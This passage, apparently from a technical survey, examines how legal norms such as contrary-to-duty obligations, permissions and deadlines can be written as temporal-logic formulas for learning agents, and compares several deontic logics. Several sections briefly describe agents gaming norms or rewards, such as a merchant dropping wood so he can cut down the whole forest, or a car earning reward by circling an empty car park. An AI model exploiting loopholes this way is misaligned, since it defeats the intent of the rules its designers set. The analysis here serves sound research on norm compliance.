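This can take away a choice that the norms leave open. Suppose a driver can meet her obligation at a red light either by braking or by pulling over. The printed algorithm makes whichever action it tests first mandatory. The state is then no longer forbidden, so the algorithm doesn't add the other action as an alternative. Joining all the suitable actions with "or" would correct this.

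### The environmentally friendly merchant

In the game, a merchant crosses a forest to reach a market. He can cut down trees for wood and mine rocks for ore, and he earns rewards for extracting, picking up and delivering resources. Bandits attack him in some areas, and he may not step back into the cell he just left.

The first set of norms requires him to be environmentally friendly:

- He must not harm the environment.
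- Deforestation counts as harming the environment.
- Picking up wood counts as deforestation.
- As an exception, he may pick up wood if he isn't carrying any.

Neufeld and colleagues describe picking up wood as a move from a state with loose wood in the merchant's cell (*wood*) to one in which he has just collected something there (*collected*). If *carrying* means that he already has wood, the resulting specification simplifies to

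G((*wood* ∧ *carrying*) → X¬*collected*).

On the best path under this formula, the merchant brings one piece of wood to market. Along the way, he still cuts down trees whose wood he can't take, because cutting earns a small reward and no norm forbids it yet.

The second version makes cutting down a tree count as deforestation too, and adds a permission that depends on another permission: if the merchant may pick up wood, he may also cut down a tree. The specification now has a second part,

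G((*tree* ∧ *carrying*) → X¬*wood*),

where *tree* means that there is a tree in his cell. He now cuts down one tree and takes its wood.

In both versions, the path matched the behaviour of an agent under a "normative supervisor", which uses the theorem prover during the game to filter out forbidden actions. However, Neufeld and colleagues picked the best compliant paths by hand, because the shielding software they wanted to use was still under development. The match is therefore evidence that the formulas allow the right behaviour, but not that an agent would learn that behaviour from them.

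The second formula is also too broad. It describes cutting down a tree as being at a tree now and at loose wood in the next state, but this also happens when the merchant walks from a tree to a neighbouring cell that already contains wood. The formula therefore forbids him to enter that cell while he is carrying wood. None of the norms forbids this, so the formula has the unintended effect of removing a weak permission.

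The choice of labels causes this problem, and other labels would avoid it. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* mentions LTL specifications with facts of the form "this agent has just performed this action". With a fact *cut* for "he has just cut down a tree", the formula would be G(*carrying* → X¬*cut*), which leaves him free to walk. But every such fact doubles the number of combinations that the algorithm has to test.

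The permission itself has a loophole that better labels would not close. The merchant may cut down a tree whenever he isn't carrying wood, so if he drops his wood after each tree, he can lawfully cut down the whole forest. This resembles what Alcaraz calls norm avoidance, in which a learning agent games the norms.

### A second reason to collect personal data

Even a correct formula loses information about how permissions depend on each other. In the Privacy Act, a company may collect personal information (*A*) only with a court order (*C*), and medical information (*D*) only if it is permitted to collect personal information. Leaving aside the defence of destroying the data, the specification for full compliance is

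G(*A* → *C*) ∧ G(*D* → *C*).

If Parliament adds the customer's consent (*K*) to section 1 as a second ground, the first formula becomes G(*A* → (*C* ∨ *K*)). Section 3 hasn't changed, but its permission depends on the one in section 1, so the formula for medical information has to become G(*D* → (*C* ∨ *K*)).

An engineer couldn't have worked out the new specification from the old one and the text of the amendment. A neighbouring country could have the same section 1 but a section 3 that forbids anyone to collect medical information without a court order. Before the amendment, the two acts would have the same compliant runs and therefore equivalent specifications. If both countries then made the same amendment to section 1, consent would be enough for collecting blood-test results in the first country but not in the second.

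Alechina and colleagues correctly explain that, under the permission in section 3, collecting medical information is not a violation under the same conditions in which collecting personal information is not a violation. But their formulas only record what those conditions were at the time, without requiring them to stay the same.

Using a single fact, *authorised*, in both formulas would record this, but the engineer still couldn't make the amendment just by adding a formula. Her specification would be

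G(*A* → *authorised*) ∧ G(*D* → *authorised*) ∧ G(*authorised* ↔ *C*).

If she adds G(*K* → *authorised*), the specification implies G(*K* → *C*), so customers may consent only when there is a court order. She has to replace the definition instead.

She could instead leave the definition open from the start by writing only G(*C* → *authorised*). Adding G(*K* → *authorised*) would then cause no trouble, but *authorised* could also be true when there was neither a court order nor consent, so the formulas would no longer forbid anything. She needs to assume that *authorised* is false unless some rule makes it true. This is a form of closed-world reasoning, which *Temporal Answer Set Programming* lists, along with defaults, as something monotonic LTL doesn't allow.

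In a defeasible logic, the engineer only has to add a rule for consent and run the algorithm of Neufeld and colleagues again. Five facts give 32 combinations. Before the amendment, 12 of them are bad, and afterwards only 6 are, because the other 6 include consent. The algorithm takes exponential time, but it only has to run once if the law stays the same. After an amendment like this one, the engineer has to derive a new formula, and an agent that learned from the old one has to train again before it can use the new permission.

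## Can a temporal formula say how a wrong is to be put right?

Some rules, called contrary-to-duty obligations, apply only to people who have already broken another rule. For example, a library requires its members to return books on time, and requires those who don't to pay a fine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains that we have such rules because most people neglect their duties from time to time, and it still matters what they do next.

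### Gentle murder

In 1984 the philosopher James Forrester published an example with two obligations: you ought not to kill, but if you kill, you ought to kill gently. These can lead to a contradiction in standard deontic logic, where anything that follows from an obligatory act is also obligatory. If Smith is going to kill Jones, he ought to kill him gently. Killing gently implies killing, so Smith ought to kill Jones, which contradicts the first obligation.

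LTL avoids this contradiction because it has no operator for "ought". The two compliance specifications, G¬*kill* and G(*kill* → *gently*), can both be true of the same run. But the second follows from the first, since a run without killings contains no brutal ones, so adding it rules out no further runs.

Deontic logic has the same redundancy. Suppose you promise to help a friend on Friday, and you ought to apologise on Saturday if you let her down. One way to write the second duty is O(¬*keep* → *apologise*), where *keep* means that you keep the promise. In standard deontic logic, this formula follows from O*keep* alone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts that against the formula, because the duty to apologise doesn't seem to follow from the duty to keep the promise.

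### Repairs that settle the matter

A library member who returns a book late and pays the fine is in good standing again. Her obligation to pay is compensatory, meaning that fulfilling it makes good the original violation. Under the defence in the Privacy Act, a company that illegally collects addresses can likewise make good the violation by destroying them. An obligation to kill gently if one commits murder is not compensatory, because fulfilling it does not make good the murder.

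Legal codes contain repair duties of both kinds. Under the EU's AI Act, a "notified body" is an organisation appointed to assess AI systems. If it stops meeting the requirements for that role, the authority that appointed it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the appointment. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) classes this as a contrary-to-duty obligation involving several agents, because one organisation fails in its duties and another must act. Withdrawing the appointment limits the damage but doesn't excuse the organisation that failed.

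The library's rules and Forrester's both forbid an act and then prescribe what to do if someone does it anyway. Because they share this form, whoever writes the formulas has to know from another source whether the repair puts the wrong right.

### Full and weak compliance

Neufeld and colleagues define two kinds of compliance for any set of norms:

- A run is fully compliant if it complies with every obligation in the set.
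- A run is weakly compliant if, for every obligation O(*p*|*q*) that it violates, the set contains another obligation O(*r*|*s*) with which it complies, where *s* is equivalent to *q* ∧ ¬*p*.

The condition *s* describes the breach, and *r* is the repair. Every fully compliant run is also weakly compliant, because it violates nothing. Alechina and colleagues used the terms differently for the Privacy Act, requiring a weakly compliant run to contain a breach.

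Read literally, the definition requires the repair to occur in the same state as the breach. That suits gentle killing, but people usually pay fines later. To cover a fine, *r* has to be a temporal formula such as F *pay*.

For a set with just one primary obligation and its repair, the two specifications are:

- Full compliance: G(*q* → *p*) ∧ G((*q* ∧ ¬*p*) → *r*)
- Weak compliance: G((*q* ∧ ¬*p*) → *r*)

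### One obligation is always idle

Neufeld and colleagues prove that each specification makes one of the two obligations superfluous. Under full compliance, the repair obligation is superfluous because no fully compliant run contains *q* without *p*, so the duty to repair never arises. Deleting it from the norms leaves an equivalent specification.

Under weak compliance, the primary obligation is redundant. A run fails only if it breaks that obligation without making the repair, and the secondary obligation alone rules this out.

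The effect on gentle murder is easy to see:

| Run | Fully compliant? | Weakly compliant? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody kills | Yes | Yes |
| One gentle killing | No | Yes |
| Ten gentle killings | No | Yes |
| One brutal killing | No | No |

Both results assume that no other obligation conflicts with either of the two. The second result has two further conditions, and each excludes some ordinary laws.

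First, no other norm may depend on the primary obligation being in force. The Privacy Act fails this condition because section 3 depends on the ban in section 1. If someone deletes section 1 but keeps the duty to destroy the data, nothing forbids collecting addresses, so section 3 allows blood tests too and Governatori's paradox returns. Neufeld and colleagues are right that weak compliance suits his scenario, but one has to specify it with Alechina and colleagues' formula, not by deleting the ban.

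Second, the repair must not have a repair of its own. Suppose drivers may not park in a bay, those who do must pay a fine, and those who don't pay must do community service. A driver who parks, refuses to pay and does the service is not weakly compliant, because she broke the parking ban and didn't pay the fine that repairs it. If we delete the ban, she becomes weakly compliant, because she has broken only the obligation to pay the fine, which the service repairs. The ban therefore makes a difference here, though an odd one, since most people would say that the service settles the matter. Governatori's operator ⊗ can be chained to let the service settle the matter, with *b*₁ ⊗ *b*₂ ⊗ *b*₃ making each item obligatory once the previous one has failed.

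Weak compliance works for library fines because the library gets its book back and is paid for the delay. It doesn't work for murder because, as Neufeld and colleagues put it, the duty to kill gently should not give anyone a licence to murder. Many fines are closer to the murder case. A speeding fine is a penalty rather than a fee for driving fast, but weak compliance allows a rich driver to speed every day as long as she pays.

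### The pacifist merchant

Neufeld and colleagues tried both specifications in their merchant game. When bandits attack, the merchant can fight, negotiate by handing over his goods, or try to escape, which always fails in the version they used. Three norms make him a pacifist:

- He must stay out of dangerous areas.
- If he is in one, he must negotiate.
- Unloading his goods counts as negotiating.

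As in the later test with restraining bolts, he has to cross one dangerous area to leave home but can avoid the second. He should therefore give the bandits what he has when he crosses the first area, and avoid the second.

For full compliance, the algorithm that derives formulas from norms produces a specification equivalent to G¬*danger*, so the merchant has to stay at home. The specification no longer includes the duty to negotiate, as the first result predicts.

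For weak compliance, Neufeld and colleagues deleted the ban on dangerous areas and ran the algorithm again. The result simplifies to

G(*danger* → (¬*empty* ∧ X *empty*)),

where *empty* means that he is carrying nothing. The best path under this formula leads through both dangerous areas. The formula is also stricter than it looks. He may not enter a dangerous area empty-handed, since he would have nothing to give. And his cell must stop counting as dangerous as soon as he has paid, or he would be in danger with empty hands in the next state and violate the formula.

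The normative supervisor, which reasons in a deontic logic, produced the intended behaviour. But the comparison is uneven, because Neufeld and colleagues again chose the paths for the LTL formulas by hand and trained no shielded agents. This hardly matters for the full specification, since no training method could get the merchant out of his home area without violating G¬*danger*. For the weak specification, the hand-picked path shows that the formula allows him to enter the second area, and an agent that learned well would have a reason to enter it, because that route earns a higher reward.

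A deontic logic alone does not solve the problem either. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) trains agents with penalties based on defeasible deontic logic, and lists contrary-to-duty obligations among the method's limitations. It leaves open whether an agent could learn to handle them without a supervisor intervening.

### Several formulas, ranked

A formula is either true or false of a run, so sorting runs into three classes takes two formulas. If full compliance ranks first and weak compliance second, a run without killings is better than one with a gentle killing, which is better than one with a brutal killing. Neufeld and colleagues suggest a similar approach for future work, in which an agent with several objectives would aim for full compliance where possible and settle for weak compliance where full compliance is unlikely.

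This ranking would not be enough for the pacifist merchant. He has to cross one dangerous area on any journey, so full compliance is out of reach from the start. Weak compliance would then decide alone, and it allows him to cross both. One remedy is to evaluate the ban afresh after the first area, because G¬*danger* can still be true of the rest of the journey. Another is to count the breaches of each norm separately:

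| Behaviour | Dangerous areas entered | Failures to negotiate |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses the first, negotiates, avoids the second | 1 | 0 |
| Crosses both and negotiates in each | 2 | 0 |
| Crosses the first, fights, avoids the second | 1 | 1 |

The first row is at least as good as the others in both columns, so it is best whichever norm matters more. In Forrester's example, the norms' order of priority does matter. Two gentle killings break the first norm twice and never break the second, while one brutal killing breaks each norm once. Both cases total 2 breaches, which would be a problem for the agents that Alcaraz describes from Neufeld's earlier work, because they estimate one total number of violations and minimise it before considering reward.

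The later restraining bolts keep the norms separate but still use temporal formulas to detect violations. Neufeld and colleagues included contrary-to-duty obligations in their 2024 case studies, and their 2025 version lets a designer rank the norms. The trouble in the 2022 merchant example therefore came from combining everything into one true-or-false specification, not from using temporal language.

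### Formulas about broken formulas

Neufeld and colleagues also mention a more expressive logic, linear dynamic logic on finite runs (LDLf), which they say can express weak compliance naturally. They cite a 2014 paper on business software by De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, *Monitoring Business Metaconstraints Based on LTL & LDL for Finite Traces*.

LDLf adds regular expressions to LTLf. If ρ is a pattern of steps, the logic has two new kinds of formula:

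- ⟨ρ⟩φ: some initial part of the run matches ρ, and φ is true of what follows it.
- [ρ]φ: φ is true of what follows every initial part that matches ρ.

This is enough to express the rule that the patient must take a pill every other day and may choose on the days between, which LTL can't express. In LDLf the rule is [(*true*; *true*)\*](*pill* ∨ *end*), which means that after any even number of steps, including zero, she takes a pill or the record has ended. De Giacomo and colleagues note that the extra expressive power doesn't increase computational complexity.

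Their main example is a shop where customers may not cancel an order after closing it. The rule is φ = G(*close* → ¬F *cancel*), and a customer who breaks it must pay a supplement. They show how to turn "φ is permanently violated" into an LDLf formula, which can then serve as the condition of another rule:

(φ is permanently violated) → F *pay*

This is called a metaconstraint because it is a constraint about the state of another constraint. The construction derives the condition from the automaton for φ, so nobody has to work out what counts as a breach. If the shop changes its cancellation rule, the software can derive the new condition from the new rule. The LTL approach has no equivalent, so if the Privacy Act is amended, someone has to rewrite the LTL formulas by hand.

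The rule above also accepts a supplement that the customer paid before cancelling. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore give a second version, meant to require payment after the breach. As printed, it requires a later payment after every initial part of the run that contains the breach. The whole run is one such part and nothing follows it, so no payment is ever enough. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020), an extended version of their paper, replaces [ρ] with ⟨ρ⟩, so that a payment after some initial part containing the breach is enough.

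The corrected rule has the same weakness as ⊗, because one repair after the first breach settles all later breaches too.

### Does repair need the stronger logic?

De Giacomo and colleagues justify moving to LDLf by saying that LTLf can't, in general, describe the partial runs that could still be extended to satisfy a given LTLf formula. If that were true, LTLf often couldn't express "φ is permanently violated", which means that no continuation satisfies φ.

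The claim is too strong. *Languages recognised by finite semigroups, and their generalisations* (2020) presents the classical theorem that, on finite sequences, LTL defines exactly the sets described by regular expressions that use "not" but no unlimited repetition. Equivalently, LTLf can define a set of runs exactly when some deterministic automaton recognises it without ever cycling through two or more states as the same input sequence repeats. The pill rule fails this test because an automaton that receives *pill* repeatedly has to alternate between "due today" and "free today".

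*Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2022), the journal version of the monitoring work, proves that the automata for all four monitoring verdicts have the same states and transitions as the automaton for φ and differ only in which states are accepting. Changing the accepting states can't create a new cycle, so if φ is an LTLf formula, some LTLf formula expresses that φ is permanently violated.

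For the shop that formula is F(*close* ∧ F *cancel*), and the whole repair rule can be written as

G(*close* → G(*cancel* → F *pay*)).

This requires a payment after each late cancellation, which the metaconstraint doesn't. But an engineer has to find the formula, and it may be long if φ is complicated. So for a primary rule written in LTLf, LDLf adds a general method for referring to the rule's violation, but it adds expressive power only for rules like the one about the pills.

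LDLf doesn't make the idle obligation useful either. Joining φ and the repair rule with "and" gives a formula equivalent to φ, because the repair rule is trivially true whenever φ is. The proof that full compliance makes repair superfluous uses nothing specific to LTL, so it applies to LDLf too. The monitoring software helps by reporting on each constraint separately. After a late cancellation, it shows the shop's rule as permanently violated and the repair rule as temporarily violated until the customer pays. The 2022 article adds metaconstraints that specify which of two conflicting constraints should prevail.

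### Repairs for breaches that never happened

A duty to repair depends on somebody noticing the breach. Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, tested such a duty on a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a nine-cell grid. The rule uses the ⊗ operator of Governatori, a co-author, and reads "the cube must stay out of the centre cell ⊗ it must leave the centre cell". When the second part applies, the nearest legal cell becomes the robot's new goal.

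In one experiment, a green sign permitted the robot to use the centre. At the third step, the researchers ended this permission by turning the sign white and added a rule that the cube must return to its starting cell. The cube was in the centre then in 152 of 400 runs, and in 112 of those it had been there legally until the sign changed. One step later, 114 of the 152 cubes were in a legal cell. Waldner and colleagues credit the repair rule, but the added rule also required the cube to leave the centre, so the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

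The robot estimates the cube's position from camera images, with an average error of 3 centimetres on cells about 13 centimetres wide. For the agent that treats the law as binding, the system's log contains 129 duties to leave the centre. In 68 of these cases (53%), the cube wasn't in the centre. The inference was correct, but the position estimate was wrong, so the robot interrupted its task to repair a breach it had not committed. A temporal formula given the same position estimates would have detected the same false breaches.

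## Can a richer logic express both time and duty?

Some duties in the EU's AI Act arise because an organisation no longer meets a requirement that it used to meet. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* concludes that a logic for such cases needs operators for both obligation and time. LTL has only temporal operators. Several logics add norms to these operators, and between them they can express most of what a compliance specification leaves out. Most of the trouble therefore comes from using LTL alone, not from temporal logic in general.

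### Norms with a deadline and a sanction

*Reasoning about Normative Update* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2013) keeps norms separate from the model of what agents can physically do. Each norm has a triggering condition, an obligation or prohibition, a deadline and a sanction. A rule about invoices might be

(*invoice*, O *pay*, *day30*, *fine*).

The norm comes into force when an invoice arrives and stays in force until the customer obeys or violates it. If she hasn't paid when day 30 arrives, the fact *fine* becomes true in that state. To make a norm unbreakable, the designer uses a special sanction, and every run on which that sanction occurs is deleted from the model.

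Whether a state contains a violation depends on how the agent got there, so the sanctions belong to the tree of possible runs. The formula for detecting violations uses the operator "since" to look for an invoice with no payment after it. As printed, it applies "since" to the present state, which contradicts the rest of the formula unless the invoice arrives on the deadline itself. Applying "since" to the previous state fixes this.

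Engineers can then check what an agent can achieve within a given limit on sanctions. The formula E≤Z F *home* means that the agent can get home while incurring at most the sanctions listed in Z. For example, they could check whether a robot lawnmower can reach its shed with no more than one fine for driving on the flowerbed.

The system has no permissions (P stands for prohibition). A breach cannot trigger a further duty, because conditions may mention only physical facts, not sanctions. After a violation, a norm lapses until its condition is true again. The condition on the mower's ban is always true, so the ban is triggered at every step and the mower gets a sanction for each step spent on the flowers. But the customer's duty to keep a positive balance is triggered only when she opens her account, which she does once, so she gets only one sanction for being overdrawn on days 5 and 6.

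### Violations with a date

Early versions of Anderson's reduction could not represent two violations of the same norm. René Mellema and Frank Dignum solve this in *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* by dating each violation. Their logic extends CTL\* with a clock, operators for the past and an operator for what an agent brings about. One of its formulas might mean "Ann violated norm 1 at time 4 by littering". Once this formula is true, it stays true in every later state. If Ann litters again at time 6, a second formula becomes true.

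Other formulas record that an agent has repaired a violation or been punished for it. They compare the number of repairs with the number of outstanding violations, so one repair can't count for several.

Mellema and Dignum apply this to a public square. One norm forbids littering there, and anyone who breaks it must pick up the litter. A second norm imposes a fine on those who leave the square without picking it up. A third requires bystanders to call out the offender, and a fourth requires others to call out bystanders who kept quiet.

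The logic has no operator for permission, and its prohibitions are too easily true. An act is forbidden to Ann if the conditional "if she does it now, a violation follows" is true. So, as in the LTL version of Anderson's reduction, whistling counts as forbidden to her whenever she isn't whistling. Mellema and Dignum acknowledge that using implication brings in the traditional problems of such conditionals. Obligations in the logic also can't overlap, so a tenant has no obligation to pay June's rent until she has paid May's or missed the deadline for it.

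### Duties and rights

Kharraz, Leucker and Schneider (2021), in *Timed Dyadic Deontic Logic*, attach time intervals to obligations, prohibitions and permissions. In their example, a customer must collect her goods at home three to five days after ordering. If she misses the delivery, the courier leaves a notice and she must collect the goods from the post office within seven days. She may then return them within thirty days. As a formula, this is

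(O[3,5] *home* ▷ O(*collect* |[0,7] *notice*)) ; P[0,30] *return*,

where ▷ means "or failing that" and the semicolon means "and then".

The logic evaluates each run with two relations. The "duty" relation is true if the customer did what she had to do, and the "right" relation is true if she used a permission. A separate function gives the date of a breach.

| What the customer does | Duties met? | Right used? |
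|---|---|---|
| Collects at home on day 3, returns the goods on day 31 | Yes | Yes, since the thirty days run from collection |
| Gets a notice on day 5, collects on day 18 | No, the breach dates from day 12 | No |
| Collects at home on day 3, returns the goods on day 37 | Yes | No, the period ended on day 33 |

The late return in the third row doesn't break any duty, because the contract doesn't forbid it. Kharraz and colleagues mention a strict form of permission that also forbids the act outside the interval.

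A permission in this logic can't make an exception to a ban. If one norm permits an act on days 3 to 5 and another forbids it on days 4 and 5, the norms conflict, because using the permission on day 4 breaches the ban. This definition would reveal the conflict between the national permission for ambulances and the town's ban on its bridge, and LTL formulas can't show that conflict. But the definition doesn't determine which rule prevails, and Kharraz and colleagues left the algorithm for finding such conflicts to a later paper.

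### DeoTEL

Exceptions need defaults. *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic* (Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues, 2025) takes these from answer set programming, where one writes rules that may depend on the absence of information and a solver computes the sets of facts that the rules support. Temporal equilibrium logic already combined answer set programming with the operators of LTL, and the paper's logic, DeoTEL, adds obligation and prohibition.

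It has two kinds of negation. "∼*p*" means that *p* is known to be false, while "not *p*" means only that nothing supports *p*. Here Forb *p* means "*p* is forbidden", since F already means "eventually". Strong permission, Perm *p*, is ∼Forb *p*, which is explicit information that *p* is not forbidden. If Forb *p* is merely unsupported, *p* is only weakly permitted.

Three rules about red lights show how this works. Let *pass* mean that a vehicle drives through the light.

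- Prohibition: G((*red* ∧ not Perm *pass*) → Forb *pass*). At a red light, passing is forbidden unless something permits it.
- Exception: G((*red* ∧ *emergency*) → Perm *pass*). Vehicles on an emergency call may pass.
- Duty after breach: G((Forb *pass* ∧ *pass*) → XO *fine*). Whoever passes illegally must pay a fine in the next state.

Suppose an ambulance passes one red light on a call and another on the way back to the station.

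| State | Facts | What follows in DeoTEL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | *red*, *emergency*, *pass* | Perm *pass* |
| 1 | *red*, *pass* | Forb *pass*, which the driver violates |
| 2 | none | O *fine* |

To find this result, the solver checks the "not" conditions against a complete candidate run. It then rejects the candidate if a smaller set of facts would also satisfy the rules. A candidate with Perm *pass* in state 1 fails this test because no rule supports that permission, so the rules still hold without it.

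The compliance specification for the first two rules is G((*red* ∧ ¬*emergency*) → ¬*pass*). It is false of this run, but we can't infer from that alone that the driver had permission in state 0, that the ban was still in force in state 1 when she broke it, or that she owes a fine in state 2.

If the law also exempts police cars, an engineer using DeoTEL can add G((*red* ∧ *police*) → Perm *pass*), and Forb *pass* no longer follows for a police car. Adding a formula to an LTL specification can never remove a conclusion in this way.

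But LTL can reproduce the whole table if the labels also contain facts about norms. One adds *perm*, *forb* and *owed* to the labels and defines them as follows:

- G(*perm* ↔ (*red* ∧ *emergency*))
- G(*forb* ↔ (*red* ∧ ¬*perm*))
- ¬*owed* ∧ G(X*owed* ↔ (*forb* ∧ *pass*))

Soldà and colleagues prove that such a translation into LTL exists, with polynomial size, for a fragment of DeoTEL that covers all their examples. So temporal logic can express which norms are in force and who has broken them. But it lacks the defaults, so after the police exemption someone has to replace the first formula or run the translation again.

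DeoTEL also tolerates some conflicts between norms, including the one in Forrester's gentle murder. An act can be both obligatory and forbidden if it is known whether the agent does it, because one of the two norms is then violated. Otherwise, the rules have no solution.

Soldà and colleagues handle deadlines with what they call a repeater, which renews a norm in each state until a stopping condition is met or another rule cancels it. They apply it to quarantine rules in a pandemic. Someone who tests positive must stay in quarantine until she tests negative, and the duty continues even if she goes out for a day. If she does go out, she must pay a fine by the end of the month. She may leave during an emergency, and the end of the lockdown cancels the duty to stay in.

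Repeaters can also express a permission that someone may use only once, such as the right to return a product. But they don't count how many times they are triggered, so a patient who leaves quarantine on three days before paying owes only one fine at the end of the month. The second and third breaches add nothing because the repeater is already active.

Two further design choices can surprise rule writers. A duty to pay counts as violated only if ∼*fine* is recorded, so the lack of a recorded payment is not a violation unless a rule such as G(not *fine* → ∼*fine*) makes it one. The logic also treats "she must brake or pull over" as equivalent to "she must brake, or she must pull over". The rules therefore have one solution for each duty, and a driver who pulls over instead of braking has broken the duty in one of them. Soldà and colleagues accept this because it avoids Ross's paradox, in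 which a duty to post a letter implies a duty to post it or burn it.

### Duties attached to choices

Another recent logic uses Thomason's idea that "ought" depends on the choices open to someone. In *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, Rong and Ding (2025) combine X and U with an operator for "agent *i* sees to it that". At each moment, at least one of an agent's possible actions is allowed. She ought to bring about *p* if all her allowed actions guarantee *p*, and *p* is permitted if it is true on some possible history in which she takes an allowed action.

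Neither definition depends on what a person actually does. A passenger can therefore be smoking when she ought not to, and people can be permitted to whistle even if nobody ever does. Temporal operators apply directly to these duties, as when a borrower must pay interest until she has repaid the loan.

The logic can also express the power to change someone's duties. For example, while Ann owns a phone, Bob has a duty not to sell it, and she can end that duty by giving him the phone. Rong and Ding prove that their axioms are complete and that an algorithm can decide whether any given formula is valid. But each model specifies outright which actions are allowed, so the logic has no defaults from which to derive exceptions. *A Temporal, Deontic, Conditional Logic with Typicality*, by Alviano, Giordano and Theseider Dupré, adds defaults to a temporal deontic logic as statements about what is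 typically the case.

Giving each agent its own "ought" also shows whom a norm binds, which a compliance specification doesn't. *Synchronous Agents, Verification, and Blame* (2023) instead gives each of two parties a separate run, which makes it possible to tell which party interfered with the other. It also includes an operator for repairing a broken contract.

*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) combines a logic from this family with one for probabilities over branching futures, which it describes as better suited than LTL to stochastic environments. The aim is to find the learning agent's best-performing policy among those that meet its obligations.

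### The normative supervisor

One can also leave the temporal operators out and give the legal reasoning to a separate program. Neufeld, Bartocci, Ciabattoni and Governatori introduced such a program, the normative supervisor, in 2021. It runs beside a learning agent and filters its actions. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, analysed and revised it. In the revised version, each new state leads to the following steps:

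1. The supervisor turns the state's labels into facts and the norms into defeasible rules, with permissions as defeaters.
2. For each available action, a theorem prover derives what is obligatory and what is the case.
3. The supervisor counts a violation for everything that is obligatory but not provably the case.
4. It keeps the actions with no violations or, if there are none, those with the fewest.
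5. The agent takes whichever remaining action has the highest expected reward.

When the pacifist merchant meets bandits, every action violates the ban on dangerous areas. Fighting also violates the duty to negotiate, so the supervisor allows him only to hand over his goods.

The supervisor can't look ahead because it evaluates only the current state and action. Neufeld gives the example of a self-driving car that planned its route without regard to the law. It follows a one-way street to a private road, where it must either trespass or reverse illegally. In a simplified version of Pac-Man, supervision sharply reduced both the agent's scores and its win rate.

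Training can instead incorporate norms by penalizing actions that the prover classifies as non-compliant. The agent then learns to avoid such dead ends. But with a single fixed penalty per step, the merchant fought the bandits, because fighting drew no larger a penalty than negotiating and was more profitable.

Neufeld's remedy is to rank the criteria. The agent first minimises the expected discounted number of steps on which it breaks any rule, then the number of violations in the current step, and only then considers reward. Trained this way, the merchant negotiated. On a map with four dangerous areas, he chose to enter the second because avoiding it would have forced him through two others later. An odd side effect of the ranking is that the agent prefers one step that breaks five rules to two equally distant steps that break one rule each.

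Calling the prover at every step is slow, so Neufeld computes a "normative filter" in advance, a table with the number of violations for each action and each combination of the facts that the norms mention. Building it for the merchant took 484 milliseconds. It cut the time for 500 training episodes from 733 milliseconds to 3, so at that rate it takes about 330 episodes to make up the time spent building the table. But the table doubles in size with each additional fact.

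Neufeld concludes that the supervisor can't handle temporal obligations. It can't detect that a customer has missed a thirty-day deadline, for example, unless the labels already record how long the invoice has been unpaid.

### What each system costs

| System | Permission | Repeated breach | Duty after breach | Deadlines | Computational cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norms with sanctions | None | One sanction each time the norm is triggered | Only the sanction | Any condition on physical facts | PSPACE-complete to check a model with one agent |
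| Violation modalities | No operator | A dated record of each | Repair and punishment, counted separately | One at a time for each norm | Unknown |
| Timed dyadic deontic logic | Explicit, but can't override a ban | Dates the first breach | A second-best duty | Time intervals | Not stated |
| DeoTEL | Explicit, and can override a ban | Recorded in each state | Any norm, but repeated duties merge | Any condition, and cancellable | EXPSPACE-complete, or PSPACE-complete for a fragment |
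| Normative supervisor | Explicit, and can override a ban | Counted at each step | Only within the same step | None | Linear in the number and length of the rules for each proof, exponential in the number of facts for the filter |

PSPACE problems can be solved with memory polynomial in the size of the input, while EXPSPACE problems may need exponential memory. The figures for the first system are for checking formulas against a given model, whereas those for DeoTEL are for deciding whether a set of rules has any solution. LTL satisfiability is also PSPACE-complete, so by this measure the DeoTEL fragment is no harder than LTL. When Soldà and colleagues published DeoTEL, they still planned to implement it with telingo, which *Computational methods for Dynamic Answer Set Programming* (2025) describes as the first solver for temporal answer set programs.

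Reasoning in a logic without time can take much less computation. Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, restrict obligations to single facts and other norms, which excludes duties such as "brake or pull over". Checking whether a set of such statements is consistent is NP-complete, as in ordinary propositional logic. Each norm has a weight, and the agent chooses the decision whose violations have the lowest total weight. If the agent's relevant beliefs are true and some further conditions hold, ordinary optimisation software can find that decision. The weights also handle exceptions and duties that arise after a breach, but any deadline has to be among the facts the agent is given.

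## How do learning agents behave when norms are written as temporal formulas?

Reinforcement-learning agents respond to rewards, so a designer who wants one to follow a norm has to express the norm in numbers. The designer can reward the agent for obeying or penalise it for disobeying. These methods can have different effects, because an agent rewarded for obeying may learn to waste time.

### The restraining bolt

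*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) uses rewards to encourage a learning agent to follow norms. A restraining bolt, named after a Star Wars device that keeps robots obedient, is a list of LTLf formulas, each with a reward. After every step, the agent receives the reward for each formula that is true of the run so far, in addition to any reward from its own task.

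The agent doesn't need to perceive the facts the formulas mention. In one example, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party, and the bolt requires it to give each guest exactly one of each, with no alcohol for minors. The robot detects only its own position and the locations of people and trays. The bolt has separate sensors for guests' identities, ages and what they have received. It sends the robot only the rewards and the current state of each automaton, which serves as the robot's memory. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that the robot can learn an optimal policy from this information.

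With two guests, the robot learned to follow the rules after about a minute of simulation. In the arcade game Breakout, two agents with different abilities learned to clear the columns of bricks from left to right under the same bolt. The method doesn't guarantee compliance, even after training, because a bolt may require something the agent can't do.

These formulas describe tasks that an agent can complete. In the experiments, each run, or episode, ended when the agent satisfied the formula, could no longer satisfy it, or reached the maximum number of steps.

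### Rewards for doing nothing

Conditional norms are different because an agent satisfies them without effort whenever their condition doesn't hold. Neufeld and colleagues give the example of a rule that cars must stop when pedestrians are at a crossing, with the compliance specification G(*pedestrian* → *stopped*). While no pedestrian appears, the formula stays true and the bolt rewards the car at every step, so the car might earn more reward by circling an empty car park than by driving to its destination.

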